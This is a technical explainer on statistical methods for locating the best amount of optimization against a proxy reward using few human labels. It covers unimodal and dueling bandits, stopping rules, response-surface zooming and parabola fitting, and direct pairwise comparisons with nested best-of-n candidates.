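Yu and Mannor (2011), in *Unimodal Bandits*, adapted golden-section search to noise by measuring four settings per round, including the two ends of the range, with enough samples to make a wrong elimination unlikely. The small risk of a wrong elimination still adds up over the rounds. Kunne, Maggi and colleagues, in *Anytime Backtrack Unimodal Bandits and Applications to Cloud Computing*, let the search correct its mistakes by also measuring one setting beyond each end of the current range in each round. If one of those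 outside settings comes out best, the search widens the range again in that direction.

Kunne and colleagues proved that their search converges on the peak if the curve has at least some minimum slope everywhere else. Under this condition, the number of samples per setting has to grow by a factor of about 2.6 each round. A smooth peak does not meet the condition, because its slope approaches zero near the top. Differences between settings then shrink with the square of the search range's width, and the number of labels needed to detect them grows with the inverse fourth power of that width. Each round of golden-section search on a smooth peak therefore needs almost seven times as many labels per setting as the one before.

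### Earning reward and finding the best arm

Researchers study this problem as a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each setting is an arm, and collecting a label at that setting is a pull of the arm. In a single-peaked bandit, the average payout rises up to one arm and falls after it.

Much of the research on single-peaked bandits concerns a gambler who wants to earn as much as possible while learning. Yu and Mannor measure performance by regret, the total expected reward the gambler loses by not always pulling the best arm. Combes and Proutiere (2014), in *Unimodal Bandits*, proved that the lowest achievable regret eventually depends only on the best arm and its neighbors, however many arms there are. Their algorithm, OSUB, chooses among the arm with the highest average so far and its neighbors, favoring arms that could plausibly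 yield more than their averages suggest.

Regret matters to a developer who tests settings on real users, because some of them receive worse responses during the test. In a labeling project, only raters see the responses, and a label costs the same at a bad setting as at a good one, so only the final choice matters. A developer who uses raters to find the peak therefore faces a best-arm identification problem.

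To keep regret low, OSUB pulls the best arm's neighbors a number of times that grows only logarithmically with the total number of pulls. But a developer who wants to confirm the peak has to give those neighbors a fixed share of the labels.

### Why the labels belong near the peak

Poiani, Jourdan and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Arm Identification in Unimodal Bandits*, calculated these shares. They asked how many observations a method needs on average if its probability of choosing the wrong arm must be at most δ. For any method, the number is at least

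T* · log( 1/(2.4δ) ),

where T* depends on the curve. They then proved that the division of observations that achieves T* uses only the best arm and its immediate neighbors. Every other arm's share approaches zero as δ does.

A single-peaked curve never falls on the way to its peak. Suppose the developer is testing n = 4, 10, 25, 68 and 256, and n = 25 is the best. If the peak were at n = 256 instead, the win rate at n = 68 would be at least as high as at n = 25. Labels showing that n = 25 beats n = 68 therefore rule out n = 256 as well, even if the developer has hardly tested it. Likewise, labels showing that n = 25 beats n = 10 rule out n = 4.

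If both neighbors are equally far below the best setting, the best division gives 41% of the labels to the best setting and 29% to each neighbor. Under the best-of-n law, by contrast, the best design puts every label far from the peak. Without a formula, labels at a distant setting can indicate which direction to search in but not which setting near the top is highest.

### Curves that hide their peak

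The developer doesn't know at the start which three settings matter, and finding them also takes labels. In a second theorem, Poiani and colleagues showed that this initial search can be expensive. They considered K curves that are completely flat except for one arm, which is better than the rest by some gap. Each curve has its spike at a different arm. For any method with an error probability of at most 1/4, at least one of these curves requires an average of

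K / (64 · gap²)

observations or more, if the noise is normal with variance 1.

On such a curve, an arm away from the spike gives no information about which direction to search. The developer has to try the arms one by one, so doubling the number of arms doubles the bound, even if the developer assumes a single peak.

The bound is too low to use as a labeling budget. A yes-or-no label has a variance of at most 1/4, which reduces the bound by a factor of about four. With ten settings and a spike of 5 percentage points, the bound is then only 16 labels, far fewer than any real method would need. The theorem is more useful as a warning against testing a long list of settings without a reason. An overoptimization curve is unlikely to look like an isolated spike. In the running example, the win rate rises by more than 11 points between n = 1 and n = 4, so even a few labels show which direction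 to search.

### When to stop and where to look next

Poiani and colleagues turned the first theorem into a stopping rule that compares each setting only with its neighbors. For setting i and neighbor j, with measured win rates p_i > p_j from m_i and m_j labels, the evidence that i is better is W = z²/2, where

z² = 4(p_i − p_j)² / (1/m_i + 1/m_j).

This is the rule for normal noise, with the variance set to 1/4 for yes-or-no labels. Here z is the number of standard errors by which i leads j. If i is not ahead, the evidence is zero.

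A setting has to beat both neighbors, so its score is the weaker of the two pieces of evidence. The developer stops when the highest score passes a threshold, and chooses the setting with that score. This setting may not have the highest measured win rate, since a setting with few labels can have a high win rate by luck.

The threshold is much stricter than the usual 1.96 standard errors because the developer checks the results after every label, and each check is another opportunity for a false lead to appear by chance. With ten settings, a 5% error probability and 10,000 labels so far, the threshold Poiani and colleagues used to prove their guarantee requires a lead of almost 6 standard errors, and the looser one in their simulations requires about 4.

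They also considered a rule that adds up evidence from all the arms. When its threshold did not depend on the number of arms, the rule stopped far too early and gave wrong answers, because small chance differences at many arms added up to what looked like strong evidence. The local rule avoids this by using at most three arms at a time.

To decide where the next label goes, they developed UniTT, a method that picks a leader and a challenger:

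1. Calculate a confidence interval for the win rate at every setting.
2. For each setting, check whether some single-peaked curve with its peak there passes through all of the intervals. Set the settings that fail aside for now.
3. Among the rest, choose as leader the setting whose win rate could be highest.
4. Choose as challenger the neighbor that the leader has the least evidence of beating.
5. Label one of the two, so that the leader receives about half of the labels over time, then repeat.

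The single-peak assumption saves labels in step 2. If the interval at n = 25 lies entirely above the interval at n = 68, no single-peaked curve can peak at n = 68 or n = 256, so neither can become the leader. Giving the leader half of the labels is simpler than calculating the ideal share, and at very high confidence it needs at most about 3% more labels.

Poiani and colleagues tested UniTT and two other new methods, O-TaS and U-TaS, which estimate the ideal division directly. They ran each method 1,000 times on simulated curves with normal noise and an allowed error probability of 1%. On curves with 10 or 11 arms, the three new methods needed the fewest observations. With 100 arms and steadily falling payouts, UniTT and O-TaS performed best, while U-TaS did worse than a method that ignored the single peak, because it kept sampling arms that were clearly bad. All observed error rates were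 below 1%.

The simulations show that the single-peak assumption saves observations if a method uses it well, but the simulated curves were much easier than a typical overoptimization curve. Neighboring arms differed by at least 0.2 standard deviations of the noise on the steadily falling curves, and the spike on the flat curves was 0.4 standard deviations high. In the running example, n = 25 beats n = 10 and n = 68 by only about 0.013 standard deviations of a single label. The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so telling those settings apart takes more than 200 times as many observations as detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations.

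### Fixed budgets and batches

Under a stopping rule, the developer does not know in advance how many labels the search will need. A fixed-budget method instead uses a set number of labels and tries to minimize the probability of a wrong choice. In *UB3*, Ghosh, Rahman and colleagues (2023) designed a fixed-budget method for wireless transmitters, which must quickly find the antenna beam with the strongest signal.

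UB3 resembles golden-section search but works in rounds. In each round, it measures the two ends of the remaining range and two settings that divide it into thirds. If one of the two settings on the left scores highest, it drops the right third of the range; otherwise it drops the left third. When three settings remain, it uses the last third of the labels on them. With ten settings and 3,600 labels, UB3 runs three rounds of 800 labels and a final round of 1,200. A developer could send these out as four weekly batches within a six-week labeling contract.

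Ghosh and colleagues proved an upper bound on UB3's error probability, with leading terms such as exp(−T·D²/16), where T is the budget and D is the smallest difference between neighboring settings. How fast the error falls does not depend on the number of settings. This does not contradict the theorem about flat curves, because the bound assumes that neighboring settings always differ by at least D, which rules out such curves. The bound is of little use near a flat peak. If D is 0.6 percentage points, the bound stays above 100% until the budget reaches several hundred thousand labels.

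In simulations with 16 beams, UB3 found the best one more than 95% of the time within 100 measurements, while the competing methods needed at least 200. Ghosh and colleagues tested radio signals, so the comparison between methods is more relevant here than the number of measurements. UB3 never reopens a range it has dropped, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest adding a way to backtrack, as Kunne and colleagues did.

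Measuring settings in batches gives a developer fewer chances to use earlier results when choosing the next settings. With exact measurements, measuring five settings one after another narrows the range containing the peak to 15% of its original length. Measuring five evenly spaced settings at once leaves a third of the range, because the peak could be anywhere between the two neighbors of the best setting. *Golden Block Search for the Maximum of Unimodal Functions* (1968) extended golden-section search to simultaneous measurements. Its method does not require knowing the number of measurements in advance, and with one measurement per block it is ordinary golden-section search.

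The disadvantage is smaller with human raters because each setting needs hundreds or thousands of labels anyway, and the developer can collect those together. The developer could spread the first batch across the whole range, then give about 40% of each later batch to the best setting so far and 30% to each of its neighbors. Other settings that the results have not yet ruled out should still receive a few labels, in case the first batch pointed to the wrong part of the curve.

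Batches also let the developer stop with a smaller lead, because they require only a few checks of the results. With ten settings, nine could be chosen wrongly, and each of those nine has a neighbor toward the peak that is at least as good. Five checks therefore give 45 chances for a false lead. Dividing a 5% error probability equally among them requires a lead of about 3.1 standard errors over each neighbor, compared with 4 to 6 when checking after every label. The 3.1 figure is approximate because the number of labels at each setting depends on earlier results.

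### Searching for turning points during training

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used an adaptive search to find such turning points in a language model. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations, using two proxy rewards. METEOR measures word overlap with the real next line, and an intent score checks whether the reply has the same purpose, such as asking a question. They wanted to find the value of each proxy beyond which quality falls.

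They considered human ratings too expensive and replaced them with an average of six automatic text measures. Three measure similarity to the real reply, and three measure variety or length. They chose these measures so that overoptimization would occur, not to represent human preferences.

In a first experiment, ten training runs each maximized only one of the two proxies, the METEOR score or the intent score. Quality rose and then fell in both cases. A surface fitted to the results peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. This point differed from the turning points for each proxy alone because the two scores are correlated. New models trained to reach and hold these values did better than models with targets 10% lower or higher.

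To avoid the ten preliminary runs, they searched for the targets during a single run with the Nelder–Mead method, which needs only measurements of quality and no information about slopes. It works with three pairs of targets, which form a triangle:

1. Train the model toward each pair of targets and measure the quality reached.
2. Replace the worst pair with one on the opposite side of the triangle.
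3. If the new pair is very good, try going further in that direction. If it is poor, try a point closer to the other two, or shrink the whole triangle around the best pair.
4. Repeat until the triangle settles.

The search took one run of 256,000 training steps, while the ten preliminary runs took 128,000 each. The final model performed well, and the triangles moved toward high points on the surface from the first experiment. One search ended at a local maximum, but others found the highest point. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of achievable targets was small, so the starting triangle may already have included a good pair. They suggest trying Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of the curve to choose where to measure next.

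This experiment shows that a developer can look for a turning point during training, but it saved computation, not human labels. The quality measure was automatic, so the researchers could use it freely. With human raters, chance errors would sometimes make the method replace the wrong pair. Moskovitz and colleagues also stored each score and reused it whenever the search returned to nearly the same targets, so they would never remeasure a score that was high by chance.

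Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that the training method limits the language model without regard to which responses resemble the reward model's training data. They say this keeps the language model close to its starting point, so it may miss better responses that the reward model could still score reliably.

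### Flat peaks and good-enough settings

The main objection to searching without a law is that neighboring settings near a flat peak are almost impossible to tell apart. If the developer in the running example tests n = 4, 10, 25, 68 and 256, Poiani and colleagues' lower bound implies that identifying n = 25 as the best with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 labels on average, as long as raters compare each setting with the starting model and not with the other settings. A finer grid makes the problem worse. If two settings tie for the best, a rule that must identify a single winner before stopping might never stop.

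The developer can instead accept a setting that is good enough. They choose a tolerance ε and an error probability δ, and require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true win rate of the chosen setting is at most ε below that of the best setting tested. The number of evaluations needed then depends on ε, which the developer controls, instead of on the unknown gap.

Yu and Mannor use a simple procedure with this guarantee, which does not even require a single peak. To choose among m settings, the developer collects

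(4/ε²) · log(2m/δ)

labels at each and picks the one with the highest measured win rate. For five settings, a tolerance of 2 points and an error probability of 5%, this comes to about 53,000 labels per setting, more in total than identifying the exact peak. But the formula is very cautious. With the usual normal approximation for win rates, about 6,300 labels per setting are enough, or 31,000 in total. That is about a fifth of the cost of identifying n = 25 exactly, and an adaptive method could reduce it further by dropping bad settings early.

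The local stopping rule must be changed to offer this guarantee. A setting that scores higher than both neighbors must be the peak, but a setting within ε of both neighbors may still be far below it, because many small steps can add up to a large climb. In the running example, n = 5 is within 1 point of both n = 4 and n = 6, yet it is 2.4 points below the peak. The developer therefore has to compare the candidate with every setting that could still be the peak. The developer can safely stop once the upper confidence limits of all those settings are at most ε above the candidate's lower limit, provided the limits account for repeated checks.

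A researcher who needs the peak's location can instead report every setting the labels have not ruled out. In the running example, that might be the range from n = 10 to n = 68.

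## Zooming in and fitting a local curve

Any smooth curve with a rounded top looks like a parabola near its peak. A developer who doesn't know the law for the whole curve can therefore find roughly where the peak is, collect the remaining labels around it, and fit a parabola to them. The top of the parabola is the estimate of the peak.

Fitting a parabola uses labels from both sides of the peak to locate it, so the developer does not have to tell nearly equal settings apart. The estimate also keeps approaching the true peak as labels accumulate, whatever formula the curve follows, as long as the developer gradually narrows the window of settings used in the fit. The width of that window is difficult to choose because the curve hardly bends in a narrow window, where noise makes the peak hard to locate, but may no longer resemble a parabola in a wide one.

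### From a slope to a parabola

George Box and K. B. Wilson introduced this strategy, which statisticians call response-surface methodology, in 1951. NIST's *Optimization Designs*, a set of teaching slides, compares it to climbing a mountain. Far from the top, a straight slope describes the ground well enough, but near the top the climber needs a quadratic. In *Product Design with Response Surface Methods*, Box explains that industrial experimenters often had results within days or hours, so they could revise their ideas as they went. He complains that researchers and teachers of statistics concentrated on one-shot experiments, in which the experimenter supposedly knows the right region and model in advance.

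With only one variable, the method reduces to three steps:

1. Label two settings and calculate the slope between them.
2. If the curve is clearly rising, move both settings up and repeat.
3. When the slope is close to zero, label a third setting between the two and fit a parabola.

In the running example, the win rate is 4.2 points higher at n = 4 than at n = 2, but only 0.1 points higher at n = 68 than at n = 10. The peak must therefore lie in or near the range from n = 10 to n = 68.

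A developer who starts at n = 1 can only increase n, so they don't need the slope to choose a direction, as an experimenter with several variables would. They can therefore use most of the labels for step 3.

### Stepping uphill with paired labels

Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1952), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Maximum of a Regression Function*, proposed a method that never fits a curve at all. From the current setting d_k, the experimenter takes one measurement Y⁺ at d_k + c_k and another, Y⁻, at d_k − c_k. The next setting is

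d_(k+1) = d_k + a_k(Y⁺ − Y⁻)/c_k.

If the measurement at the upper setting is higher, the experimenter moves up, and otherwise down. Two parameters shrink over time: a_k, which controls the step size, and c_k, which controls the spacing of the pair. The spacing has to approach zero so that the measured slope approaches the slope at the current setting. The values of a_k must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, or the search could stall before it reaches the peak. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the settings converge to the peak under these and two further conditions. Later work showed that neither of the further conditions is necessary. *General Bounds and Finite-Time Improvement for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, by Broadie, Cicek and Zeevi, showed this for the second.

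Broadie and colleagues also note that the method often behaves poorly in practice, mainly because the step sizes do not suit the curve. Progress is slow when the steps are too small, and the search can swing from one end of the allowed range to the other when they are too large.

Yes-or-no labels make this problem severe. The usual choice is a_k = a/k with a spacing that shrinks as k^(−1/6). Mokkadem and Pelletier (2007), in *A Companion for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Blum Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, give the minimum a for the fastest convergence, which depends on how sharply the curve bends at its peak. In the running example, a must be greater than 1.25. Suppose the developer starts at n = 4, where d = 0.8, with a spacing of 0.5 and one label on each side. More than a quarter of the time, the upper response wins its comparison and the lower one loses. The first step then raises d by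 at least 2.5, to 3.3 or higher, where n is above 100,000. About a fifth of the time the opposite happens, and the search moves below n = 1.

With 400 labels on each side instead of one, the noise in the first step falls to about 0.09 units. But a developer who receives labels in weekly batches can take only about five steps, and still has to guess a good value of *a* without knowing the curvature. Fitting a parabola removes the need to guess because it estimates the curvature from the labels.

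### A coarse grid and a closer look

Belitser, Ghosal and van Zanten (2012), in *Optimal Two-Stage Procedures for Estimating Location and Size of the Maximum*, showed that a single change of plan can be enough. They wanted a method that is simpler to run than one that moves after every observation but converges just as fast. For a curve with one variable, their procedure works as follows:

1. Spend a fixed share of the labels on a grid of settings spread over the whole range.
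2. Fit a smooth curve to the results, without assuming a formula, and take its highest point as a first estimate.
3. Choose a window half-width h, and divide the remaining labels equally among the first estimate, the setting h below it and the setting h above it.
4. Fit a parabola to the new labels only.
5. Report the highest point of the parabola within the window as the peak's location, and its value there as the peak's height.

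If the three measured values are y₋, y₀ and y₊, the parabola peaks at a distance of

h(y₊ − y₋) / ( 2(2y₀ − y₊ − y₋) )

from the middle setting.

Suppose that in the running example the first estimate is d = 1.7, which is 0.2 too high, and the developer chooses h = 0.75. The three settings are then n = 6, 48 and 1,100, with true win rates of 63.0%, 64.7% and 59.0%. The upper setting is 4 points worse than the lower one, and the expression in the inner brackets is 7.5 points. The formula gives a correction of −0.2, which moves the estimate to exactly 1.5.

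Real labels are noisy, and with 2,000 at each setting, the standard error of the new estimate is about 0.11. Nearly half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the curvature, which matters only because the window is off center. If the middle setting had been at the peak, the measured slope would have been close to zero, and dividing it by a slightly wrong curvature would have barely changed the estimate. A second round with a better-centered window therefore improves the estimate even if the window stays the same size.

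The first estimate has to be close enough to the peak for the window to contain it. If it is too rough, Belitser and colleagues repeat the zoom, centering each new window on the previous estimate. Two rounds of zooming after the initial grid are enough to estimate the peak's height at the best possible rate, even if the experimenter does not know exactly how smooth the curve is. That would fit within five weekly batches of labels.

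One test of the procedure used a surface with two variables and several hills. The two-stage version took 625 observations on a grid and then 70 at each of nine points around the first estimate, for a total of 1,255. The alternative was a single grid of 1,296 observations, with smoothing tuned to give that grid its best result. Over 10,000 repetitions, the two-stage estimate of the peak's location had a smaller mean squared error despite using fewer observations. It remained better over a range of window sizes, but windows that were too small or too large increased its error.

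Human labels are much noisier than these observations. The noise in the simulation had a standard deviation of 0.1, about a third of the height of the tallest hill. A single label has a standard deviation of about 0.5, more than three times the 15-point gain at the peak of the running example. Relative to the height of the peak, the noise is about ten times larger, so matching the simulation's precision would take about a hundred labels for each observation in the simulation.

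### What adaptivity buys

Theorists compare designs by how fast the error shrinks as the number of observations, N, grows. This rate depends on how smooth the curve is. A curve has smoothness 3 if, near any point, the gap between the curve and its best-matching parabola grows no faster than the cube of the distance from that point. Both of Gao and colleagues' laws meet this condition near their peaks.

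For such a curve, the error in the peak's location shrinks as N^(−2/7) under the best fixed design and as N^(−1/3) under the best adaptive one. *Estimating the Minimizer and the Minimum Value of a Regression Function* (Akhavan, Gogolashvili and Tsybakov, 2022) compares the two kinds of design for location and height, and gives rates for the loss. The table applies its results to 10,000 labels.

| Target | Error, fixed design | Error, adaptive design | Fixed error ÷ adaptive error at 10,000 labels |
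|---|---|---|---|
| Location | N^(−2/7) | N^(−1/3) | 1.6 |
| Height | N^(−3/7) | N^(−1/2) | 1.9 |
| Loss | N^(−4/7) | N^(−2/3) | 2.4 |

Based on the rates alone, a fixed design would need about 46,000 labels to match an adaptive one with 10,000, whichever of the three the developer is estimating. Each rate is also multiplied by a constant that depends on the noise, the shape of the curve and the details of the method, and the table treats all these constants as equal. If the adaptive design's constant for location were 1.6 times the fixed design's, its advantage at 10,000 labels would disappear. The rates also assume the worst curve of a given smoothness and a fixed design that covers the whole range. A developer who already knows roughly where the peak is can use a narrower grid and will gain less from adapting.

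The rates are a more reliable guide to how progress slows. Halving the error in location takes 8 times as many labels with an adaptive design and 11 times as many with a fixed one. Halving the error in height takes 4 times as many with an adaptive design and 5 times as many with a fixed one. Loss falls fastest because it depends on the square of the error in location.

These results require the curve to bend by at least some minimum amount. Akhavan and colleagues note that without this condition, the best adaptive rate for loss slows to about N^(−3/7), which is slower than the N^(−4/7) a fixed design achieves on curves that meet it. On a curve with a long plateau, the first stage gives little indication of where to zoom in.

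### How wide the window should be

Suppose that the window is centered on the true peak, and the developer splits m labels equally between d* − h and d* + h. The difference between the two measured win rates has a standard error of 1/√m, so the slope between them has a standard error of 1/(2h√m). Dividing the slope by the curvature κ, the rate at which the slope falls, gives the distance from the center of the window to the estimated peak. The standard error of the location is therefore

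1/(2κh√m).

The variance falls as 1/h², so doubling the width of the window improves precision as much as collecting four times as many labels. (Some labels must also go to the middle setting to estimate the curvature. Dividing them into equal thirds, as Belitser and colleagues do, takes half as many labels again for the same precision.)

If the curve is not symmetric around its peak, a wide window biases the estimate by shifting the top of the fitted parabola toward the side that falls more gently. For small h, the shift is h²/6 times the ratio of the curve's third derivative to κ, both taken at the peak. Mokkadem and Pelletier's analysis of the paired-label method contains the same term.

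The best-of-n law has no third derivative, so its parabola does not shift at all. Under the reinforcement learning law, R = H·x(1 − log x) with x = d/d*, the curvature at the peak is H/d*² and the third derivative is H/d*³. The estimate therefore shifts upward by about

h²/(6d*).

When h is half of d*, the shift is about 4% of d*. The next table shows how the two errors trade off with 10,000 labels, for a curve that follows the reinforcement learning law and peaks at d = 1.5 with a 65% win rate. The last column is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

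| Half-width h | Settings labeled | Standard error of d* | Shift | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | n = 10 and 68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | n = 6 and 147 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | n = 4 and 430 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1.00 | n = 2 and 1,400 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The best half-width follows from minimizing the combined error:

h/d* = ( 4.5/(H²m) )^(1/6).

This is 76% of d* with 1,000 labels, 52% with 10,000, and 36% with 100,000. Because the sixth root changes so slowly, a developer can choose a reasonable window without knowing the curve's height very well. Belitser and colleagues recommend the same exponent for their zoom.

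Zooming in therefore hardly narrows the range at realistic budgets. The best window for 10,000 labels runs from about n = 4 to n = 430, which covers most of the settings a developer would consider testing. It mainly leaves out very large values of n, where the competing laws lead to different conclusions about the peak.

Fitting a parabola still depends less on knowing which law is correct. With all the labels at d = 3, choosing the wrong one of the two laws changed the estimated peak from 1.10 to 1.50, while a parabola with h at half of d* is wrong by at most 4% under either law. But the parabola is less precise than the best design for the best-of-n law if that law is correct. For the same peak, a curve that follows the best-of-n law bends twice as sharply as one that follows the reinforcement learning law, so the parabola's standard error at h = 0.75 is then half of what the table shows,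 or 5/√m. The best design puts all its labels at d = 3 and has a standard error of 1.25/√m. The parabola needs 16 times as many labels to match it, or 24 times as many if the developer divides them into equal thirds.

A developer could also fit a cubic, which largely removes the shift. But with labels divided equally among five evenly spaced settings in the same window, the cubic needs about 12 times as many labels as the parabola does with three settings. Under the reinforcement learning law, removing a bias of 4% would not justify the extra labels.

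### Designing for the wrong model

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, asked how an experimenter should choose a design when the fitted model is always somewhat wrong. In one case they considered, the experimenter fits a straight line to a quadratic curve over the region from −1 to 1 and wants to minimize the average prediction error. They measured the spread of a design by the root mean square distance of its points from the center.

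The best design spreads the points as widely as possible if only noise matters, and uses a spread of 0.58 if only bias matters. Box and Draper expected noise and bias to contribute about equally in typical experiments. The best spread is then 0.62, almost the same as if there were no noise. Even when noise contributes four times as much as bias, the best spread is only 0.72. They concluded that if an experimenter has to ignore one of the two, it may be better to ignore the noise.

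Box and Draper's warning against the widest possible design, which looks best to anyone who trusts the model completely, also applies to locating a peak. Their advice on width does not carry over directly, because they wanted good predictions across a fixed region, and the best design for that stays wide even without noise. Someone who only wants the peak's location would shrink the window toward zero if the labels were perfect. At the best half-width in the calculation above, the variance is twice the squared bias, so neither can be ignored. Box and Draper also wanted a design to reveal when the model fits badly, which for a parabola requires at least four settings.

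Research on how to divide a training budget between a language model's size and the amount of training text provides a recent example. Researchers commonly train models of several sizes with the same total computation, fit a parabola to their prediction errors against the logarithm of model size, and take the lowest point as the best size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to noiseless simulated data in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. On a mildly asymmetric curve, the estimate of the best amount of text was wrong by 0.3% when the sizes ranged from half to twice the best one, and by 5.1% when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times. On a strongly asymmetric curve, the corresponding errors were 1.7% and 23%. On a symmetric curve, there was no error for any range of sizes.

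The pattern reversed when Czech and colleagues centered the sizes on three times the best value, and the narrowest range gave the largest error. A developer who is unsure of the first estimate should therefore start with a wider window than the formula suggests and narrow it after re-centering. In published Llama 3 data, discarding curves that were poorly centered or had little bend removed nearly all of the wasted computation that Czech and colleagues attributed to the parabola method. They recommend fitting the full law instead, which is good advice when there is strong evidence for the law, as there is for training budgets.

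A window does not need hard edges. Joseph, Tian and Wu, in *Adaptive Designs for Stochastic Root-Finding*, studied a related problem: finding where a rising curve crosses a target value. They fit a straight line to all the observations but give less weight to those far from the estimated crossing, in proportion to

1/( σ² + τ²(x − θ)² ),

where σ is the noise in one observation, θ is the crossing and τ describes how much the true curve might depart from a line. In one simulation, the search started far from the crossing and used ten observations. The mean squared error was 0.003 with these weights and 0.027 with equal weights. The improvement was similar on three other curves.

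A peak is a point where the slope crosses zero, so the same idea should work for a parabola. A developer could then keep using the coarse-grid labels, which Belitser and colleagues leave out of the final fit. However, Joseph and colleagues mostly simulated measurements with little noise, and they left the details for yes-or-no data to future research.

### Measuring the height with fresh labels

The labels that best locate the peak lie on either side of it, so they are poor for measuring its height. In the running example, the win rates at d = 0.75 and d = 2.25 are both 3.75 points below the peak, so their average underestimates its height by that much, however many labels the developer collects.

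Moving the two settings closer together reduces this error but makes the slope harder to measure. Mokkadem and Pelletier proved that the paired-label method cannot avoid this tradeoff. With the best spacing for estimating location, both errors shrink as N^(−1/3). If the developer narrows the spacing until the height error shrinks at almost N^(−1/2), the location error shrinks only at about N^(−1/4). They solve this by collecting additional observations at the current estimate of the peak and using only those to estimate the height. The location error then shrinks as N^(−1/3) and the height error as N^(−1/2), as fast as if the developer had known the peak's location.

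This works because a small error in location has very little effect on the height. In the running example, a setting 0.12 away from the peak has a win rate only 0.1 points lower. If the developer measures that setting with 2,000 fresh labels, the standard error is 1.1 points, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the labels rather than the error in location. Akhavan and colleagues split the data the same way in fixed designs, using half to locate the peak and half to estimate its height. They point out that a fairly crude method of locating the peak is accurate enough for estimating the height.

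The height of the fitted parabola also converges at N^(−1/2) and could in theory replace the extra labels, but it is biased upward. Noise that tilts the parabola in either direction shifts its top sideways and raises it above the parabola's value at the center. In the running example, with 1,000 labels divided among three settings and h = 0.75, the bias is more than half a percentage point, partly because so few labels give only a rough estimate of the curvature. Fresh labels at the chosen setting avoid this bias. They also measure the win rate of the system the developer would deploy, so the estimate remains valid even if the parabola fits the curve poorly.

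## Asking raters to compare two settings directly

The methods so far estimate how often each setting beats the starting model, then compare the estimates. A developer who wants to know whether n = 25 is better than n = 10 can instead show raters one response from each and ask which they prefer.

Comparing two settings directly takes fewer labels than comparing each with the starting model, because the developer doesn't have to measure how far both are above that model to choose between them. In best-of-n sampling, the two settings can also share candidate responses. They then often return the same response, which nobody has to label. Together, these two effects reduce the labels needed to compare n = 16 with n = 32 by a factor of 16.

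### One comparison instead of two

Suppose a developer splits N labels equally between two settings and compares each with the starting model. Each win rate has a variance of about 0.25/(N/2), so their difference has a variance of about 1/N. If all N labels compare the two settings directly, the variance is about 0.25/N. Direct comparison therefore needs about a quarter of the labels for the same precision.

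In the running example, 19,200 direct comparisons between n = 10 and n = 25 give a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the difference between separate win rates.

The fourfold saving assumes that the direct gap (the better setting's direct win rate minus 50%) equals the difference between the two settings' win rates over the starting model. Under the logistic model that reward models use, the direct gap is about 10% larger than that difference when both win rates are near 65%, which makes the saving 4.4-fold. But raters may find it harder to choose between two good responses than between a good one and a mediocre one. If this halves the direct gap, the saving disappears.

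The saving is also smaller when a developer compares the best setting with both of its neighbors. Indirect comparison can reuse the labels that compare the best setting with the starting model for both neighbors, so direct comparison reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 4.

### Nested candidate sets

Suppose the developer draws n responses to a prompt and uses the first m of them as the candidates for the smaller setting. Each of the n responses is equally likely to have the highest proxy reward, so the winner is among the first m with probability m/n. Both settings then return the same response, and the developer can record a tie without asking a rater. Only a fraction

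q = 1 − m/n

of prompts need a label. This fraction is the same for every prompt, so the labeled prompts are a fair sample of all prompts.

Let w be the larger setting's win rate on the labeled prompts. If ties count as half a win, the overall gap is q(w − 0.5). The developer knows q exactly, so all the noise comes from w, and the variance of the estimated gap is

q² · 0.25/N.

For n = 16 against n = 32, q is one half.

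| Design | Variance of the gap | Standard error with 400 labels | Labels for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each setting against the starting model | 1/N | 5.0 points | 38,400 |
| Direct comparison, separate candidates | 0.25/N | 2.5 points | 9,600 |
| Direct comparison, nested candidates | 0.0625/N | 1.25 points | 2,400 |

The developer has to generate 32 responses to each of about 4,800 prompts to find 2,400 on which the two settings differ.

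Nesting does not solve the problem of a flat peak. The true gap between n = 16 and n = 32 in the running example is only 0.1 points, so even the nested design needs about 250,000 labels to detect it. Comparing separate win rates would take 4 million.

Nesting helps most when the two settings are close together. In the running example, n = 8 and n = 10 differ by 0.42 points, and separate candidates require about 55,000 direct comparisons to reduce the margin of error to the size of that gap. With nested candidates, the settings return different responses on only 20% of prompts, but the gap on those prompts is 2.1 points, so 2,200 labels are enough to match it. As the settings get closer, the overall gap shrinks together with q, the share of prompts on which the responses differ, so the gap on labeled prompts approaches the slope of the curve against log n. A developer can therefore measure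 the slope at almost any spacing, whereas fitting a parabola to separate win rates requires a wide window.

These calculations assume that win probability changes roughly linearly with the quality gap, which is reasonable near 50%. If the model sometimes generates the same response twice, the settings agree more often than m/n, and the developer should count the agreements instead of using the formula. Reinforcement learning checkpoints share no candidates, so only the first saving applies to them.

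### Dueling bandits

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, studied how to choose a sequence of such comparisons. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two settings in each round and sees only which one wins. They wanted to tune search engines, where a user's satisfaction is hard to quantify, but clicks on a list that mixes results from two ranking methods can show which method the user prefers.

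Their method, dueling bandit gradient descent, works with a continuous range of settings. With one variable, it reduces to four steps:

1. Start at some distance d.
2. Choose up or down at random, and compare d with the setting a distance δ away in that direction.
3. If the new setting wins, move a step γ toward it. Otherwise, stay at d.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Asking raters to compare two settings resembles Kiefer and Wolfowitz's method, except that the rater makes the comparison instead of the developer subtracting two measurements. Yue and Joachims measured regret by how often users would prefer the best setting to the two they were shown. They proved that total regret over T comparisons grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the average regret per comparison approaches zero.

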